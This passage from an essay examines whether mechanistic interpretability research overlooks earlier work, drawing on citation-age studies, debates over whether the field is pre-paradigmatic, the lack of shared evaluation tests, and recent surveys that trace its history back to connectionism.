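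Defenders of the later work replied that calling it reinvention went too far. They were right about program synthesis, which shared a difficulty with the later work but had not already found the circuits in InceptionV1. Reframing an older idea can also add content. The term "entanglement" only describes mixed units, while the superposition hypothesis proposed a testable cause for them.

Defenders also pointed out that solving toy problems has often led to theories that work on real ones. Interpretability has since produced an example. In 2023, Neel Nanda's group found a rotation in a toy transformer, and two years later researchers found a similar one in mid-sized language models. The critic had accepted that basic insights can be valuable, but wanted them to lead eventually to tools that compete with other engineering methods, and saw no clear trend in that direction.

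The prediction about scaling now looks too pessimistic. Software for attribution graphs generates a possible set of steps behind a language model's output without anyone first guessing the algorithm, although people still have to interpret and test the graph. The recommendation has held up better, since Barez and colleagues count automated interpretability among the field's six main research orientations.

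### What landmark papers cited

Reference lists only partly support the charge of reinvention. The charge fits "Zoom In" best, since it cites neither the connectionists nor the research on disentanglement. Two years later, Anthropic's "Toy Models of Superposition" credited older work on disentanglement and sparse coding, though it did not cite the 2014 experiment by Jeffrey Bowers's group.

Another Anthropic paper from 2022 introduced an activation function that makes the units in a layer compete, intended to make fewer of them polysemantic. According to the 2023 critic, it discussed very little of the earlier research on such competition, although AlexNet had used a form of it ten years before. Researchers at the same company therefore treated earlier work thoroughly in one paper and carelessly in another within the same year. These papers are too few to show a trend, but they are evidence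 against the idea that the mechanistic community as a whole ignored earlier work.

### How old are the works that researchers cite?

Several groups have looked for signs of forgetting in much larger collections of references. In *Forgotten Knowledge*, Singh, Rungta and colleagues (2023) examined about 71,500 papers on language processing. About 62 per cent of the works those papers cited had appeared in the previous five years. The share of cited works that were at least ten years old reached about 30 per cent in 2014, then fell to 17.5 per cent in 2021.

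The drop looks smaller in absolute terms because reference lists grew by about 42 per cent over those seven years. At average rates, a paper with 20 references in 2014 would have cited six older works, and a comparable paper in 2021 would have cited five among about 28 references.

Singh and colleagues also found that, since about 2000, the most cited papers have cited work from a narrower range of years than less cited papers have. This could matter for newcomers, who probably read the famous papers first.

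*Is there really a Citation Age Bias in NLP?* (Nguyen and Eger, 2024) compared about 300,000 preprints from 15 fields. The table gives the average age in years of the works cited in five of those fields.

| Field | 2013 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Language processing | 10.9 | 6.2 |
| Computer vision | 9.5 | 5.9 |
| Machine learning | 10.9 | 7.6 |
| Algorithms and data structures | 13.0 | 14.2 |
| High-energy physics | 10.3 | 13.7 |

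Nguyen and Eger interpret the fall in the average age of work cited in AI as a result of the field's speed, since new results soon make older ones outdated. Growth in the number of papers can also lower the average age, even if nothing becomes outdated. The number of preprints on language processing rose almost 32-fold over these nine years, or about 47 per cent a year. If a literature grew steadily at that rate and researchers picked references at random from all earlier papers, the average cited work would be about three years old. Preprint counts probably overstate the growth, because more researchers started posting preprints. Still, the average age can fall sharply even if no one overlooks an important paper.

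In *Citation Amnesia*, Wahle, Ruas and colleagues (2024) reject growth in the number of papers as the main explanation for the fall in citation age. Using a database of about 240 million papers, they found that citation age had fallen in many fields. It fell most in language processing, by 12.8 per cent from its peak, followed by machine learning at 5.5 per cent. When they adjusted for growth by dividing the average age by the logarithm of the number of papers, the fall in language processing was still 10.4 per cent.

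This adjustment can't settle the matter, because dividing by a growing number lowers the result even when citation habits don't change. If the average age stayed at ten years while a field grew from 1,000 papers a year to 10,000, the adjusted figure would fall by a quarter.

In *From Insights to Actions*, Mosbach, Gautam and colleagues (2024) studied how interpretability research influences other work in natural language processing. They built a graph of 185,384 papers from the references and citations of papers at two leading conferences in the field, and used a classifier to identify those on interpretability and analysis. Most citations to these papers came from other subfields. Among papers outside interpretability that drew heavily on the ten most cited interpretability papers, over a third proposed new methods. But 28 of the 50 most cited papers outside the subfield showed no strong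 influence from any interpretability paper.

Interpretability findings therefore reach other researchers. But a subfield can influence other subfields even when its own researchers forget earlier work, and the graph leaves out posts on LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, where much of the early mechanistic work appeared.

None of these studies isolates rediscovery. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that they can't directly measure whether authors cite enough good, relevant older work, because that takes expert judgement. A direct study would need to sample claims from recent papers, have specialists search for earlier versions, and then check who cited whom. *Mechanist* (2026) describes a map of mechanistic research that could help. The map includes blog posts and sorts work by what it studies, where it applies and which method it uses. The paper notes that researchers often describe closely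 related mechanisms in different terms, which is one reason keyword searches miss precedents. The map could bring likely matches together, but a specialist would still have to decide whether two results are the same.

### Paradigms, waves and shared tests

Missing earlier work would do less damage if researchers still built on common foundations. The historian of science Thomas Kuhn called such foundations a paradigm, meaning shared concepts, methods and standards for what counts as a contribution. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg et al., 2025) reports that people often call the field "pre-paradigmatic". Researchers still disagree about basic questions, such as what a feature is and how to divide a network into parts.

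*Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic* replies that the field has always had a paradigm, inherited from connectionism and computational neuroscience. This paradigm includes the idea that patterns across many units can represent things, the search for the stimuli that most excite a cell, and experiments that switch off parts of a brain. The paper divides work within this paradigm into two waves. In the first, from about 2012 to 2021, researchers could make a contribution just by showing that networks contain readable structure. Polysemantic units then caused a crisis, and sparse dictionaries brought the second wave from 2022.

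The author thinks a second crisis began in 2025, as problems with the dictionaries accumulated. For example, a broad feature in a small dictionary often splits into narrower ones in a larger dictionary. A possible third wave would decompose a network's weights instead of its activity. The parts must add up to the original weights, and any one input should need as few of them as possible. The author stresses that this method isn't yet scalable or robust enough to show that it solves the problems.

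On this account, the first crisis was partly avoidable, because neuroscientists had known about cells with mixed responses since perhaps 1998. But when a reader asked what this meant for researchers, the author doubted that knowing the older work would have saved a huge amount of time. The author may be right about polysemantic units, since knowing that they exist isn't enough to separate their features. The doubt is less convincing for attribution patching. Pruning researchers already knew that a gradient can give a badly wrong estimate of the effect of removing part of a network, so users of attribution patching would have learned from their work what to check.

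One reader of the post also pointed out that scientists in almost every discipline switch things off to see what happens, so ablation is weak evidence that interpretability descends from neuroscience. Others thought that people who say "pre-paradigmatic" mostly mean that the field has no good paradigm, which the post's author largely accepts. Much of the disagreement is therefore about what the word means.

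Williams and colleagues question whether all the problems in the second wave are real failures. Biologists can describe an organism by its organs, cells or molecules, and none of these descriptions is the only correct one. Dictionaries of different sizes might likewise suit different purposes, so splitting might not be an anomaly. This defence doesn't cover dictionaries that change with the random seed, because two runs with the same data and settings serve the same purpose.

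A different diagnosis is that the field has no agreed way to tell whether a result is right. Mosbach and colleagues also surveyed 138 people in language research, 61 per cent of whom did not work on interpretability. Asked what was missing, a quarter of those who answered mentioned a unified picture, and a tenth mentioned agreement on reliable methods. The 2023 critic proposed three practical tests of an explanation: whether it predicts how a model handles new inputs, whether it helps people edit the model's behaviour, and whether it lets them replace the model with a simpler program.

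In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) ask for a mathematical theory of how networks learn that makes falsifiable, quantitative predictions. They expect it to complement mechanistic interpretability much as physics complements biology. Their standard applies to a different kind of theory, but like the critic's tests, it can show that a claim is wrong whatever tradition the claim comes from.

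The lack of shared tests explains more than either view about paradigms. AxBench, for example, tested an ordinary linear classifier and a sparse autoencoder on the same detection task, and the classifier, the older method, did better. Researchers could learn this without agreeing on what a feature is. Without a common task, a new method can look like progress just by producing readable examples, and nobody can tell whether it improves on earlier methods.

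### Signs of convergence

The two communities have moved closer since 2023. That year's BlackboxNLP workshop invited mechanistic researchers to a panel on the divide, and organisers of mechanistic meetings now often invite veteran language researchers to speak. The ACL has also dropped a restriction on preprints that had discouraged some submissions. Williams and colleagues also apply the term "mechanistic" to earlier work on language and vision.

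The clearest sign that the field is starting to build on earlier work is the 2026 survey by Barez and colleagues. Its 27 authors include Fazl Barez, who helped organise the 2024 Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop, and Naomi Saphra, who co-wrote an account of the divide between mechanistic interpretability and NLP interpretability researchers. Their history begins before connectionism, with Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert's 1969 study of what simple networks can and can't represent. They trace sparse autoencoders to earlier sparse coding and dictionary learning, and compare current circuit discovery with the extraction of automata in the 1990s.

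They also use colour to distinguish formally published work from work without peer review, propose a common framework for evaluating mechanistic claims along five dimensions, and provide code notebooks that reproduce key findings. The framework and notebooks may preserve old results better than the history does, because newcomers can run an experiment before reading the papers behind it.

Other recent overviews still start late. The 11 milestones in *Unboxing the Black Box* all date from 2020 to 2023. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) covers research from 2018 onwards, with an emphasis on 2025 and 2026. It allows for foundational work where necessary but excludes "outdated works" judged irrelevant to the field's foundations or recent methods. This rule is reasonable for a review of current techniques, but it requires reviewers to already know which old papers are relevant.

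New experimental papers still miss precedents. In 2026, researchers published work on attribution patching without citing skeletonisation, and work on phoneme features in speech networks without citing the 2015 and 2017 studies. These papers may predate the new survey, so its effect on citation habits is not yet known.
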